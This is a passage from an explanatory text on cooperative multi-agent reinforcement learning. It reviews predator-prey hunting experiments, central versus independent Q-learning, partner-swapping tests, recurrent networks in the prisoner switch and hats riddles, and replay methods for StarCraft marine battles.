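Tan first gave a lone hunter a scout, an agent that moves at random, cannot catch prey and reports what it sees. If the scout is 4 cells to the hunter's right and sees prey 2 cells further right, the hunter can work out that the prey is 6 cells away, beyond a sight depth of 2. The hunter uses the scout's sighting only when it has none of its own. It needed fewer steps per capture with a scout, and the gain grew with the scout's range of sight.

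Two hunters can also scout for each other. Whether that helped depended on how far they could see:

| Sight depth | During training, compared with independent hunters | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Worse | No difference |
| Middle | No difference | Better |
| Longest | Better | Better |

Tan thinks learning slows down because a short-sighted hunter cannot stay with the prey for long, which gives its partner little useful experience of catching up. The reports also add possible inputs, and so more values to learn, because prey may now appear at positions far outside the hunter's own square.

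Hunters can share what they have learned as well as what they see. Tan tried three ways of sharing learning between two hunters chasing one prey. In the first, both hunters used and updated a single table of values. In the second, they kept separate tables and averaged them every 10, 50 or 200 steps. In the third, a hunter that made a capture sent its partner the whole episode, which the partner replayed to update its own values. All three methods sped up learning in the first few hundred trials, none clearly more than the others, but they did not improve the final result. Episodes from an expert hunter that always took the shortest path to the prey helped more than any exchange between beginners.

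The single table is a forerunner of parameter sharing, but sharing can hurt agents that act in the same world, a drawback that did not show up in Tan's task. In *Cooperation and Coordination Between Fuzzy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Berenji and Vengerov let agents on a 20-by-20 grid choose which of ten short-lived rewards to pursue, with part of the relevant information hidden. When each agent had a world to itself, K agents that shared values for N steps did better than K independent agents that each learned for K × N steps, and the advantage grew as more information was hidden. When the agents acted in the same world, sharing made them do much worse than independent learners. The advantage returned when each agent shared only with a counterpart in a parallel world. Berenji and Vengerov concluded that agents competing for the same rewards need to differ, and a common set of values makes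 them alike.

Tan's joint tasks are harder because a capture needs two hunters, each in the prey's cell or next to it. With two prey on the grid, independent hunters learned to move directly toward a prey. They succeeded when they happened to chase the same one and otherwise received the step penalty. Their capture times kept fluctuating during training. A hunter cannot see where its partner is, so it cannot learn to act differently when its partner is nearby than when it is far away.

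Tan then let each hunter see its partner's relative position too. If the partner is visible over the same range as the prey, a sight depth of 2 gives up to 26 × 26 = 676 inputs. These hunters started more slowly than those that could not see their partners but finished well ahead of them. Hunters that also scouted for each other started even more slowly and finished best. Seeing the partner helped even with only one prey, when the hunters could not pick different targets. Tan took this as a sign that they had learned ways of approaching the prey together, such as herding it.

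Tan does not call hunters that see their partners "independent", but they still run independent Q-learning. Their training procedure stayed the same, and they improved because they could see more. Hunters that scout for each other must keep communicating while they hunt, whereas those that share policies or episodes need contact only during training. Such sharing is therefore an early, mild form of CTDE. It saved time but did not improve the final result.

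### One table for the whole team

*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif and Atif, 2026) varies the training procedure but not what the agents can see. Two predators chase two prey on a 5×5 or 8×8 grid with a few obstacles, and the prey also learn. A single predator can make a capture, and an episode ends after two captures or 200 steps. The six settings differ in which side is faster and whether moving uses up a limited store of stamina. Every agent sees the positions of all four agents. Only its remaining stamina is hidden, in half of the settings, so the results are relevant to centralised learning but provide little evidence about limited sight.

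In the independent version, each agent keeps a table over its own five actions and learns from its own reward. In central Q-learning, each team keeps one table over its 25 joint actions and learns from the sum of its members' rewards. To act, each member averages the joint values over its partner's five possible actions and takes the action with the highest average.

That last step treats the partner as if it acted at random, which in the climbing game leads both agents to choose c. Atif and Atif therefore added a version called joint execution, in which the team looks up the best joint action and each member carries out its part. In the climbing game, joint execution would pick (a, a).

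After 200,000 training episodes, central Q-learning with averaging did worse than independent Q-learning for both predators and prey. Atif and Atif made 24 comparisons on each grid, with ten training runs per condition. Independent learners did significantly better in all 24 on the large grid and in 22 on the small one, and the other two showed no significant difference. Central predators needed up to 18.2 more steps to finish than independent ones, and central prey were caught up to 24.4 steps sooner. Training for five times as long on the small grid roughly doubled the gap between the methods, though this check used only three runs.

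Part of the loss in performance came from the reward. When both teams on the small grid used the same method and moved at equal speed, giving independent learners their team's summed reward lengthened episodes by 3.3 steps. Replacing their separate tables with a joint one added another 4.3 steps.

In one setting, the small grid with faster prey and unlimited stamina, joint execution cut the predators' capture time from 40.8 steps to 23.7. In every setting on the large grid, it made them 6 to 15% slower than averaging did.

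None of this required much teamwork. Atif and Atif replayed the trained predators and checked whether each pair captured more prey than its members would with random partners. On the small grid, both predators were often close by at a capture, but they mostly came from the same side, and the pair beat that baseline in only 2 of 24 combinations of method and setting. On the large grid it never did. Two predators that each chased the nearest prey would produce the same pattern, and since one predator can make a capture alone, they have little reason to learn anything else. *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, by contrast, describes simulated predators that reached apparently elaborate coordination through a relatively simple decision process.

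### How a tie-breaking rule changed the winner

The large grid has about 11.3 million possible arrangements of the four agents, compared with 280,000 on the small one. A central table for the large grid therefore needs about 280 million values, and an independent agent's table needs about 57 million. With the same number of episodes, the agents visited nearly every state on the small grid many times. On the large one they reached only about half the states, and about half of those only once.

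When all values start at zero and most rewards are negative, a learner with little experience of a state tends to rank untried actions above those it has tried. Suppose a predator tries one action in a new state, receives the step penalty of −5 and arrives in another new state. With the study's learning rate of 0.25, and leaving aside the extra rewards used to guide learning, the value of that action becomes 0.25 × (−5) = −1.25. The four untried actions still have value 0, so they tie with one another and rank above the one the predator has tried.

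In 51 to 82% of visits on the large grid, independent learners gave the highest value to an action they had never taken. For central learners, the figure was 87 to 94%. On the small grid it was at most 27%. This probably explains why joint execution helped only on the small grid. Carrying out the joint action with the highest value is useful when the team has tried that action before, and on the large grid it usually had not.

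So the tie-breaking rule determined many of the moves. In the usual implementation, independent learners take the first tied action on the list, a move to the right, while central learners pick among the tied actions at random. Atif and Atif ran the comparison once with this difference and once with random tie-breaking for all learners. The table gives central Q-learning's episode length minus independent Q-learning's on the large grid, with both teams using the same method.

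| Setting | Usual tie rules | Random ties for both methods |
|---|---|---|
| Equal speed | +5.5 | −5.6 |
| Equal speed, limited stamina | +6.4 | −10.9 |
| Faster predators | +8.4 | +0.4 |
| Faster predators, limited stamina | +6.2 | −5.8 |
| Faster prey | +0.2 | −6.2 |
| Faster prey, limited stamina | +13.4 | −4.6 |

The sign of the difference flips in four of the six settings. A researcher who used the usual rules would not have detected this with ten runs and a significance test, because five of the six differences in that column are significant. The agents also passed the basic check of beating random agents in every run. On the small grid, where the agents had tried most of their options, the tie rule changed capture times by at most 2 steps.

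Central Q-learning's shorter episodes in the right-hand column could come from weak prey rather than strong predators, because the method controls both. When Atif and Atif tested each role against a common opponent, central Q-learning was worse in both roles. They recommend playing trained agents against random opponents, reporting how much of the state and action space the agents tried, and using the same tie rule for every method. Exact ties are rare with neural networks, so the tie-breaking fault may not carry over to deep learners, but they may still try only a small share of the many joint actions.

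### Pairing agents from different training runs

Apart from a few replays, all these scores come from agents playing with their training partners. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) used joint policy correlation to measure how much of their score agents keep when they change partners. A researcher repeats a two-agent experiment several times, changing only the random seed, and then pairs the first agent from every run with the second agent from every run. The average rewards form a square table, with the pairs that trained together on its diagonal.

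The game of matching symbols makes a small example. Suppose that the agents in runs 1 and 2 settled on the first symbol and those in run 3 on the second:

| | Second agent from run 1 | Second agent from run 2 | Second agent from run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent from run 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First agent from run 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First agent from run 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With D for the average of the diagonal and O for the average of all the other cells, the proportional loss is

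R₋ = (D − O) / D

Here D is 1 and O is 2/6, so the loss is 67%.

Lanctot and colleagues applied the measure to three grid games with the same field of view: 17 cells ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind. In laser tag, an agent earns a point by hitting its opponent twice with a beam, which sends the opponent back to a starting point. In gathering, agents collect apples. In pathfind, both agents earn a point when both have reached their destinations. The rewards are the two agents' combined totals.

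| Game | Trained together | From different runs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, middle map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

(The two averages for the middle map actually give 60.7%, which makes no difference to the pattern.)

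An agent sees almost everything on the smallest laser-tag map, but on the larger ones the other agent is more often out of view. While the other agent is visible, the agent can respond to what it does, whoever it is. When the other agent disappears, the agent has to rely on where its one training partner usually went. A partner from another run may have different habits, which would make those guesses wrong. The agents' networks had a recurrent layer, but memory didn't prevent the loss, because remembering where a partner went out of sight is of limited use to an agent that has only learned how one particular partner behaves.

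This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. The field of view stayed fixed while the maps grew, so distances and layouts changed along with the share of the map that an agent could see. Shrinking the view on a single map would be a cleaner test. Agents with the same view lost almost nothing in gathering and pathfind, so a limited view is not enough to cause the problem. Presumably each agent in those games could do its part without anticipating the other.

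Laser tag also differs from a Dec-POMDP because each agent scores its own points instead of sharing a reward. The learners used Reactor, which trains a policy alongside its value estimates, though Lanctot and colleagues saw similar effects with deep Q-networks.

Training with a wider range of partners reduced the loss. Lanctot and colleagues trained agents at ten levels above a random one, with each level learning to respond to a mixture of policies from the levels below. On the largest map, the loss fell from 71.7% to 15.0%. The score for agents from different runs rose from 5.71 to 15.90, while the score for pairs that had trained together fell slightly, from 20.15 to 18.72. Using only three levels reduced the loss to 24.6%. The procedure requires access to other agents' policies during training, so it is a form of CTDE.

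Atif and Atif also swapped partners between runs. They had predicted that independent predators would depend more on their usual partner than central ones would, but the results did not support this. A predator in their game can hunt alone, so such dependence has little chance to develop.

Independent learners therefore became good at Tan's hunt and at laser tag despite their limited sight. In laser tag, however, much of what an agent learned was useful only with its training partner. A benchmark that scores agents only with their training partners covers just the diagonal of the table, where scores on the largest map were more than three times as high as in the rest.

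## The prisoners' riddles: what a recurrent network adds and what it does not

The laser-tag agents played badly with unfamiliar partners even though they had recurrent networks, and Tan's hunters learned to hunt without memory. Two riddles about prisoners show more clearly what memory does for a team, because each has a known good strategy, and we can work out from that strategy what a prisoner must remember.

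### A deep Q-network with a memory

A single screen of the Atari game Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. The original DQN therefore receives the last four screens, and it has no access to anything earlier. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, replaced one layer of the network with a long short-term memory (LSTM), which carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from one step to the next. Their deep recurrent Q-network (DRQN) receives only the newest screen oₜ and combines it with the previous hidden state:

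zₜ = f(zₜ₋₁, oₜ)

A final layer turns zₜ into one value per action, so Q(zₜ, a) replaces Q(h, a). Training adjusts all the weights, including those of f, to reduce the same squared error as in a DQN, and the network tends to keep information that helps predict reward. The hidden state has a fixed size, so it cannot store a long history in full, but a summary is often enough. In the single-agent tiger problem, that summary would be the number of growls from the left minus the number from the right.

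A recurrent network cannot learn from single transitions drawn at random, because they come without a history. Hausknecht and Stone tried two alternatives. One replays whole episodes from the start and carries the hidden state forward, which makes successive samples very similar. The other starts at a random point in an episode, resets the hidden state to zero and trains on the next ten steps. This keeps the samples varied but makes it harder to learn connections that span more than ten steps. The two methods worked about equally well, and Hausknecht and Stone used the second.

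Flickering Pong tests the network's memory by blanking each screen with probability one half. A network given four screens has at most one visible screen 31% of the time, too few to judge the ball's direction. With ten screens, this falls to 1%. DRQN averaged 12.1 points and an ordinary network with ten screens averaged −9.9, although both had access to the same ten steps.

Pong was an exception. Across ten flickering games, Hausknecht and Stone found no systematic advantage for the recurrent network, and in Beam Rider it scored 618 against the ordinary network's 1,686. When both were trained on normal screens and then tested on flickering ones, however, the recurrent network lost less of its score. For a single agent, a recurrent network can make use of past observations, but a stack of recent ones often works as well.

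### Three prisoners and a light switch

*Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) studies several agents with limited views. In its switch riddle, a warden picks one of n prisoners at random every day and takes that prisoner to a room with a light switch, while the others see nothing. The visitor can turn the switch on, turn it off, leave it alone, or announce that every prisoner has now been in the room. The prisoners all go free if the announcement is true and are all executed if it is false.

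In the learning problem, each prisoner observes whether it is in the room and, if so, the position of the switch. It can choose On, Off, None or Tell in the room, but only None elsewhere. The team reward is 1 for a correct Tell, −1 for a false one and 0 otherwise. With n prisoners, an episode lasts at most 4n − 6 days, which is six days for three prisoners.

All three prisoners visit the room within six days in 540 of the 729 possible sequences, or 74%, so a perfect team averages 0.74 without discounting. A team that ignores the switch and always announces on the last day averages 0.48, because it is right 74% of the time and wrong 26%. Even that simple plan requires memory, because the observations do not include the date.

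Now suppose that the prisoners have no memory and the switch starts in the off position. They can then rule out false announcements only by never making any. A prisoner who announces on finding the switch off will be the first visitor one time in three, and the announcement will be false. Announcing only on finding the switch on is safer, but it requires some prisoner to turn the switch on after finding it off. At least one time in nine, that prisoner comes on day one and the announcer on day two, so the announcement is false because at most two people have visited.

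Such a team can still score above zero on average. If one prisoner always turns the switch on and another announces after finding it on, the team wins 40% of the time and loses 25%, for an average score of 0.16.

With memory, three prisoners can reach the full 0.74. Foerster and colleagues examined 1,000 episodes from their trained agents and found a strategy in which, after day two, "off" means that one prisoner has visited and "on" means that two have. It amounts to these rules:

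- The visitor on day one leaves the switch off.
- From day two, a newcomer who finds the switch off turns it on.
- A newcomer who finds it on is the third visitor, and announces.
- A returning visitor leaves the switch as it is.

Each prisoner has to remember the day and whether it has visited before. The day matters because the first and second visitors may both be newcomers who find the switch off, and only the second should turn it on.

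However, a prisoner can remember only its own visits. It learns about the others' visits from the switch, which is informative only if all three prisoners use it in the same way, and a better memory does not ensure that they do.

### What the learners needed besides memory

The obvious method is to give every independent learner its own DRQN. Foerster and colleagues called this the naive method and found that it performed poorly. They made three changes, and named the result the deep distributed recurrent Q-network (DDRQN). Each agent receives its own last action as an extra input. All agents share one set of weights, with the agent's number m as another input. And there is no replay memory, so the network trains only on fresh episodes. The network then estimates

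Q(oₜ, zₜ₋₁, m, aₜ₋₁, aₜ)

for each possible action aₜ. With three prisoners, DDRQN learned the optimal strategy. Removing the changes one at a time showed how much each mattered:

| Version, three prisoners | Result |
|---|---|
| All three changes | Reached the ideal score |
| Separate weights for each agent | Essentially failed to learn the task |
| No last-action input | Not much better than announcing on the last day |
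| Replay memory switched back on | Never reached the ideal score, even after 50,000 episodes |

Weight sharing mattered most, probably because the prisoners have to agree on what the switch means. With separate networks, each prisoner has to learn what "on" means while the other two are still changing how they use it, whereas an update to shared weights changes how all three set and read the switch. Much of DDRQN's success therefore comes from weight sharing, which is a mild form of centralised training.

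The last action is a useful input because the prisoners explore. A prisoner who means to turn the switch on may, by chance, leave it off. Without this input, the prisoner's hidden state contains the visit and the switch's position on arrival, but not what the prisoner did. Amato explains in *A First Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that a record of observations alone is sufficient for deterministic policies but may not be for policies that choose at random. An agent with a fixed deterministic rule could work out its past actions from what it saw.

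Foerster and colleagues also trained a team with the switch disabled. The two teams performed similarly for about 3,500 episodes. After that, the normal team did better and began to beat the last-day strategy, which dates the start of communication fairly precisely.

The riddle is harder with four prisoners because a newcomer may be the second, third or fourth visitor, and a switch with two positions cannot distinguish three cases. On most runs, the final score approached 90% of the ideal. The agents typically used one switch position to mean two previous visitors and the other to mean three. The fourth visitor then always announced, but about 5% of the time someone announced too early. On some of the remaining runs, the team did not significantly beat the last-day strategy, so the average combines teams that found a useful code with teams that did not.

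The same four researchers returned to the riddle in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They calculated the number of deterministic joint policies over T days as

4^( n(3^(T+1) − 3)/2 )

which for three prisoners and six days is about 10¹⁹⁷². They compared two ways of learning what to communicate. One treats a message as an action like any other and learns its value by Q-learning. The other, during training, passes corrections from the receiver's network back through the message to the sender's. With four prisoners and separate weights, the Q-learning version could not beat a team that did not communicate at all. The version with corrections and separate weights did about as well as Q-learning with shared weights. So sharing weights is one way to help agents agree on a code, and direct feedback from the receiver is another, but both require access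 to the partner's network during training.

The riddle has since become a routine check. *JaxMARL* (2023), a software library for multi-agent learning, includes it as a debugging tool.

### The hats riddle, where there is nothing to remember

In the second riddle, n prisoners stand in line, each wearing a red or a blue hat. Each sees the hats in front but not their own or those behind. Starting from the back, each must name the colour of their own hat, and everyone hears the answers. A prisoner's observation consists of the earlier answers and the visible hats, and the action is "red" or "blue". The team reward is the number of correct answers.

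The first prisoner to answer has no information about its own hat, but it can help the rest by saying "blue" if it sees an even number of blue hats and "red" if it sees an odd number. Suppose there are three prisoners, and the two in front wear blue and then red. The first sees one blue hat and says "red". The second now knows that the number is odd and sees no blue hat ahead, so its own must be blue. The third has heard both answers, so it knows that the only blue hat is behind it and its own must be red. The first prisoner is right half the time and the others are always right, so n prisoners give an average of n − 0.5 correct answers. With ten prisoners that is 9.5, compared with 5 for guessing.

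Each prisoner acts once and has all the information it needs at that moment. Foerster and colleagues used LSTMs here only to read lists of varying length, and the last-action input and the replay memory played no part. Removing shared weights still hurt the ten-prisoner team badly, so the benefit of sharing can't come only from helping agents to remember. Part of it is presumably that a shared network learns from the experience of all ten prisoners. Tabular Q-learning, which did far worse than DDRQN, does not generalise from one observation to another. Each prisoner has nine red-or-blue facts to consider, which makes 512 separate observations, and with twenty prisoners there would be 524,288.

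The experimenters also dealt with partners' exploration. They set epsilon to 1 − 0.5^(1/n), which is 6.7% for ten prisoners, so that in half of all episodes nobody explores. They began with few prisoners and added more whenever the team came close to the best possible score. Teams of up to twenty did well, but not always by the textbook method. This is how often the first prisoner's answer matched the odd-or-even code:

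| Prisoners | Agreement with the code |
|---|---|
| 3 | 100% |
| 5 | 100% |
| 8 | 79.6% |
| 12 | 52.6% |
| 16 | 50.8% |
| 20 | 52.5% |

From twelve prisoners on, the first answer matched the code about as often as the 50% expected from coin-flipping, yet the scores stayed close to the best possible. Foerster and colleagues believe that in these larger teams several prisoners' answers, not only the first one's, carried information about other hats. The odd-or-even code may be hard to learn for long lines because a count that misses even one hat earns nothing extra. Whatever method the larger teams used, a prisoner trained in one of them could not simply join a team that used the odd-or-even code.

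### Memory within an episode and change between episodes

DDRQN's agents had memory, and the replay memory still harmed them. Foerster and colleagues explain that the hidden state is reset at the start of every episode. It can tell a prisoner that it visited the room on day two. It cannot tell the prisoner that its partners used "on" differently 1,000 episodes ago, when a stored sample was recorded. Communication makes this worse, because the value of a signal depends entirely on how the others currently interpret it. (Later researchers found ways to repair the replay memory instead of removing it.)

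Recurrent agents may also make little use of their memory. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) built a game in which four agents each choose an action and predict what the others will choose. Each agent sees its two neighbours' previous actions, and the team reward depends on the accuracy of the predictions. The agents had separate networks and used independent PPO, a method that adjusts the policy directly, so they were independent learners but not Q-learners.

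| Agents | Four trained together | Two replaced by fixed-pattern agents |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and observations | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Observations only | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Memory, no observations | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Neither | 9.23 | 4.62 |

Agents with neither memory nor observations did almost as well as the rest. They had learned fixed behaviour that their training partners could predict without observations, and their scores roughly halved when two partners changed. The recurrent agents had learned similar behaviour, since their actions depended only weakly on their hidden states.

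Tessera and colleagues then trained new agents alongside two partners that repeated an action for a set number of steps before moving to the next. Each episode started at a random point in the cycle. No prior agreement could work here. The recurrent agents learned to identify and predict the cycle, the memoryless agents did worse, and those without observations failed. A hidden state can therefore help an agent identify which of several behaviours its partner is following, provided that training included those behaviours and that the partner's behaviour shows within the episode.

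Standard tasks differ in how much they require memory. In simulated robots whose body parts are separate agents, Tessera and colleagues found that memoryless agents did better than recurrent ones, probably because an agent needs only the current joint angles and speeds. In StarCraft-like battles with random starting positions, recurrent agents did much better.

### Learning what is hidden before learning how to act

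A DRQN learns what to remember from the reward alone, which may contain little information about the hidden state. Some recent methods first train a separate network to estimate that state. Pritz and Leung (2025), in *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, let agents act at random for a while and record the true state along with each agent's history. A recurrent network then learns to turn a history into a belief, which is a probability distribution over states. After that, each agent adds its belief to its current observation and learns separately, without access to the true state, using a version of I2Q, the decentralised method that values moves between states.

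Pritz and Leung compared this with recurrent versions of I2Q and hysteretic Q-learning on four small tasks. In one task, two agents look for a treasure hidden in one of three corners, and visiting the fourth corner reveals its location for a single step. The beliefs were spread across the corners before the visit and pointed to the correct one afterwards. The belief-based learners finished with better scores than the other two methods in this task and in two others, where agents gather rewards or search for keys and an exit, but they learned more slowly in the gathering task.

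All three methods did poorly in the fourth task. Ten agents must choose among six reward fields, and only two know which fields give higher rewards. The others would have to infer this from where the informed agents go. But the belief network had trained on random movement, in which an informed agent's path carries no information about the rewards.

This fits the suggestion from the two-agent tiger problem that estimating the world is easier than estimating what partners know. In at least two of the three successful tasks, all agents received the same observations, so there was little private information to infer. The comparison also covers only three training runs per method, and the belief-based learners had access to the true state for a period, while the other learners did not. That access makes the whole procedure a form of CTDE by Amato's definition, even if the value learning itself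 is decentralised.

A possible remedy is to collect the training data from agents that already behave sensibly. *Communications-free Collective Intelligence Via Allocentric Belief* (2026) describes a system that trains policies with full observation and then records them in action. A belief network learns from these recordings to estimate where all the teammates are, although each agent can observe only one other at a time. The partners' movements are now informative, but the estimates depend on the partners continuing to act as they did in the recordings, so the estimates could become out of date if the partners learn further.

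*Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025) instead trains each agent to reconstruct what the others observe from its own observation, with a filter that drops details irrelevant to the task. This more directly targets the information an agent lacks, but training requires the other agents' observations.

### Have transformers replaced recurrent networks?

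Transformers, which look back over a whole sequence instead of carrying a summary forward, have displaced recurrent networks in language modelling. *UPDeT* (2021) replaced the recurrent unit in a multi-agent Q-learner with a transformer and reported a significant improvement on StarCraft battles. It also changed how the network links its actions to the units it observes, so the gain may not come from better memory.

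Recurrent networks are still in regular use, usually with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one to summarise each agent's observations, actions and messages. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a value-decomposition method with a shared GRU and adds each agent's number and last action as inputs, much as DDRQN did ten years earlier. The success rate on a task where agents spread out over landmarks rose from 55% to about 71%. However, the comparison used a single training run, and it added both inputs at once, so their effects cannot be separated.

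Single-agent experiments suggest there has been little reason to switch from recurrent networks to newer sequence models. In *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025), LSTMs scored slightly higher on five Atari games than transformers and Mamba, a newer type of sequence model, and ran faster. The sequences were 160 steps long, whereas language models handle tens of thousands of words or word fragments. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025), GRUs also beat a transformer and another recent sequence model on flickering control tasks. In *RLBenchNet* (2025), however, Mamba-2 performed about as well as LSTMs and GRUs and trained much faster.

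The recurrent part may not need training. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, gave a recurrent network random weights, froze them and trained only the layers around it. In most of their single-agent tasks this worked about as well as training everything, and it cut the trainable weights in the GRU value learner by 70%. A random network still ends up in different states after different histories, and the trained layers can learn to use those differences. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) helps explain why simple memories can suffice, by proving that linear ones can track the hidden state in certain nearly deterministic environments. But Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which frozen networks failed at counting tasks, and a prisoner in the switch riddle has to count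 days.

Some newer multi-agent models instead use sequence networks to combine information across agents. The model in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective State-Space Models* (2024) runs Mamba along the list of agents, so its representation of one agent's observation can include information from the other agents' observations. An independent learner could not use this method when it acts.

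## Small StarCraft battles and target capture: learning from stored experience while partners change

The prisoners in the switch riddle reached the ideal score only with the replay memory turned off. Without replay, however, the learner gets less out of each experience, and its network may fit only the latest few episodes. Researchers have therefore tried to make replay work for teams, and some have more recently found a way to do without it with fewer drawbacks.

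### Why old samples mislead

For a single agent, an old transition remains accurate. If moving left from some cell once led into a wall, it still does, however much the agent's policy has changed. An independent learner's transitions also depend on what its partners were doing at the time, which the stored record does not include.

Suppose the row agent in the climbing game has a memory full of payoffs from when its partner played at random. The partner has since learned to play a 90% of the time, and b and c 5% of the time each. Action a is now worth 0.9 × 11 + 0.05 × (−30) + 0.05 × 0 = 8.4, but the stored payoffs for a still average −6.33. A learner that used only fresh experience would soon correct its estimate, but one that keeps sampling the old payoffs will undervalue a until they drop out of memory.

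The simplest fix is a small replay buffer, which discards old samples quickly. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Inverse Design in Photonic Integrated Circuits* (2025) recommends this for independent Q-learning because it reduces the bias from outdated samples. However, a small buffer also holds less varied experience, and it is impractical when a team needs thousands of steps to earn its first reward.

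### Weighting each sample by how likely it still is

Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed two ways to keep a large memory. The first, importance sampling, gives more weight to samples in which the partners acted much as they would now.

Assume for the moment that every agent sees the state s. Write a₋ᵢ for the actions of agent i's partners and π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) for the probability that they choose those actions. Agent i's best achievable value against these partners is

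Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) [ r + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Qᵢ(s′, aᵢ′) ]

The outer sum runs over the partners' possible actions and the inner one over next states. The reward r and the transition probabilities P are fixed properties of the game. What changes from outside as the partners learn is π₋ᵢ. Old samples appear in memory as often as the partners' old policies produced them, so the learner can correct for the change by multiplying each sample's squared error by

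w = (probability of the partners' actions now) / (their probability when the sample was stored)

With several partners, each of these probabilities is a product with one factor per partner. In the climbing game, a stored sample in which the partner played a gets weight 0.9 / (1/3) = 2.7, and a sample with b or c gets 0.05 / (1/3) = 0.15. The weighted average payoff for the row agent's action a is (2.7 × 11 − 0.15 × 30 + 0.15 × 0) / 3 = 8.4, which is the action's current value.

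This requires storing the partners' probabilities in the memory and accessing their current policies during training. Agents that learned separately in the field could do neither, so the method is a form of CTDE.

The correction is exact only if agents see the state. Otherwise, partners act on their own histories, and agent i must also average over their possible histories and the possible hidden states. The probabilities of these histories and states depend on how the partners behaved earlier in the episode. In the two-agent tiger problem, three growls from the left are much weaker evidence of where the tiger is if the partner tends to open doors. The weight corrects for what the partner does on the current step, but not for how its changed habits affect the strength of that evidence. Foerster and colleagues knew of no tractable way to compute the missing terms, so they used the same weight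 as an approximation.

Another difficulty is that the network learns mostly from a few samples and almost ignores the rest. Suppose each partner has five actions and now explores 2% of the time, so it takes its highest-valued action 98.4% of the time. Samples from early random play get a large weight only if every partner happened to take what is now its highest-valued action. With two partners, 4% of those samples meet this condition, and they carry 97% of the total weight. With four partners, only one in 625 does, and these samples carry 94% of the weight.

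To limit this, Foerster and colleagues kept each weight between 0.01 and 2 and took a root of it that depended on the number of partners. Such adjustments make training steadier, but they shift the weighted average away from its correct value.

### Telling the network how old a sample is

The second method keeps the old samples at full weight and gives the network information about when each one was collected. If an agent's input included its partners' policies, its learning problem would be stationary, because the same input would always have the same correct value. An earlier method, hyper Q-learning, adds an estimate of those policies to the input, but this is impractical when each policy is a neural network with thousands of weights.

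But the network needs to distinguish only the partner policies that generated its stored experience. These lie along a single path from the start of training to the present, so one or two numbers can mark a policy's position on it. Foerster and colleagues chose the training iteration e and the exploration rate ε, and called the pair a fingerprint. Agent i's input changes from oᵢ to (oᵢ, ε, e).

In the climbing game, the row agent could then learn that a has a value of −6.33 when ε is 1 and 8.4 when ε is low, without either estimate distorting the other. The old samples still help, since a network can reuse what the two situations have in common. A drawback is that once the partners stop changing, the network has to learn that many different fingerprints now correspond to the same value.

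If the whole team follows one schedule, an agent can work out both numbers from its own count of training steps, so the fingerprint needs much less centralisation than the weights.

### Three and five marines

Foerster and colleagues tested both methods in the strategy game *StarCraft*, where teams of three or five marines fought equal numbers controlled by the game's own program. Each agent controlled one marine and saw only the part of the map around it. For every unit in view, it received the distance, relative position, health and time until the weapon could fire again. It could move, attack a chosen enemy, stop or do nothing. The team reward was the damage done to the enemy on each step, plus the team's remaining health at the end. To win, the marines had to position themselves well and concentrate their fire on one enemy at a time.

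Training lasted 2,500 episodes, and the exploration rate fell from 1 to 0.02 over the first 1,500. The experimenters used a feed-forward network, which reacts to the latest observation, and a recurrent network with a GRU.

| Replay method | Feed-forward network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | Poor, with a marked drop late in training | Poor |
| Plain replay | Better than no replay | Better than no replay |
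| Importance weights | Slightly better than plain replay | No clear gain |
| Fingerprint | Much better than plain replay | No gain with three marines, some with five |
| Both | No better than the fingerprint alone | No better than the fingerprint alone |

Plain replay beat no replay in every case, so in these battles a lack of varied experience did more harm than experience recorded with partners' older policies. Without replay, the network overfitted to the few situations that its nearly greedy policy produced once exploration had faded. When an agent then took a random action, it reached states whose values the network had not updated for a long time, and it learned from those faulty values.

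As expected, most importance weights fell to about ε or less as exploration declined, so few samples contributed much. Foerster and colleagues suggest that the method would do better in tasks where agents can keep exploring at a higher rate.

The recurrent networks had less to gain from fingerprints because they could already estimate a sample's age. Marines move randomly early in training, so an agent that sees itself and its allies doing this has good evidence that the episode is old. To check this, the experimenters fitted a simple linear model to predict the exploration rate ε from the network's hidden state halfway through an episode. The predictions were fairly accurate even for a network trained without fingerprints, and more accurate for one trained with them.

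This helps explain why replay did lasting damage in the switch riddle, where the prisoners also had recurrent networks. A marine can watch its allies, while a prisoner has only a light switch that it sees occasionally. An "on" switch looks the same whether an early team set it at random or a later team set it using a working code. A fingerprint might therefore have helped the prisoners more than the marines, though the 2017 experiments covered only StarCraft.

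### Capturing targets at the same moment

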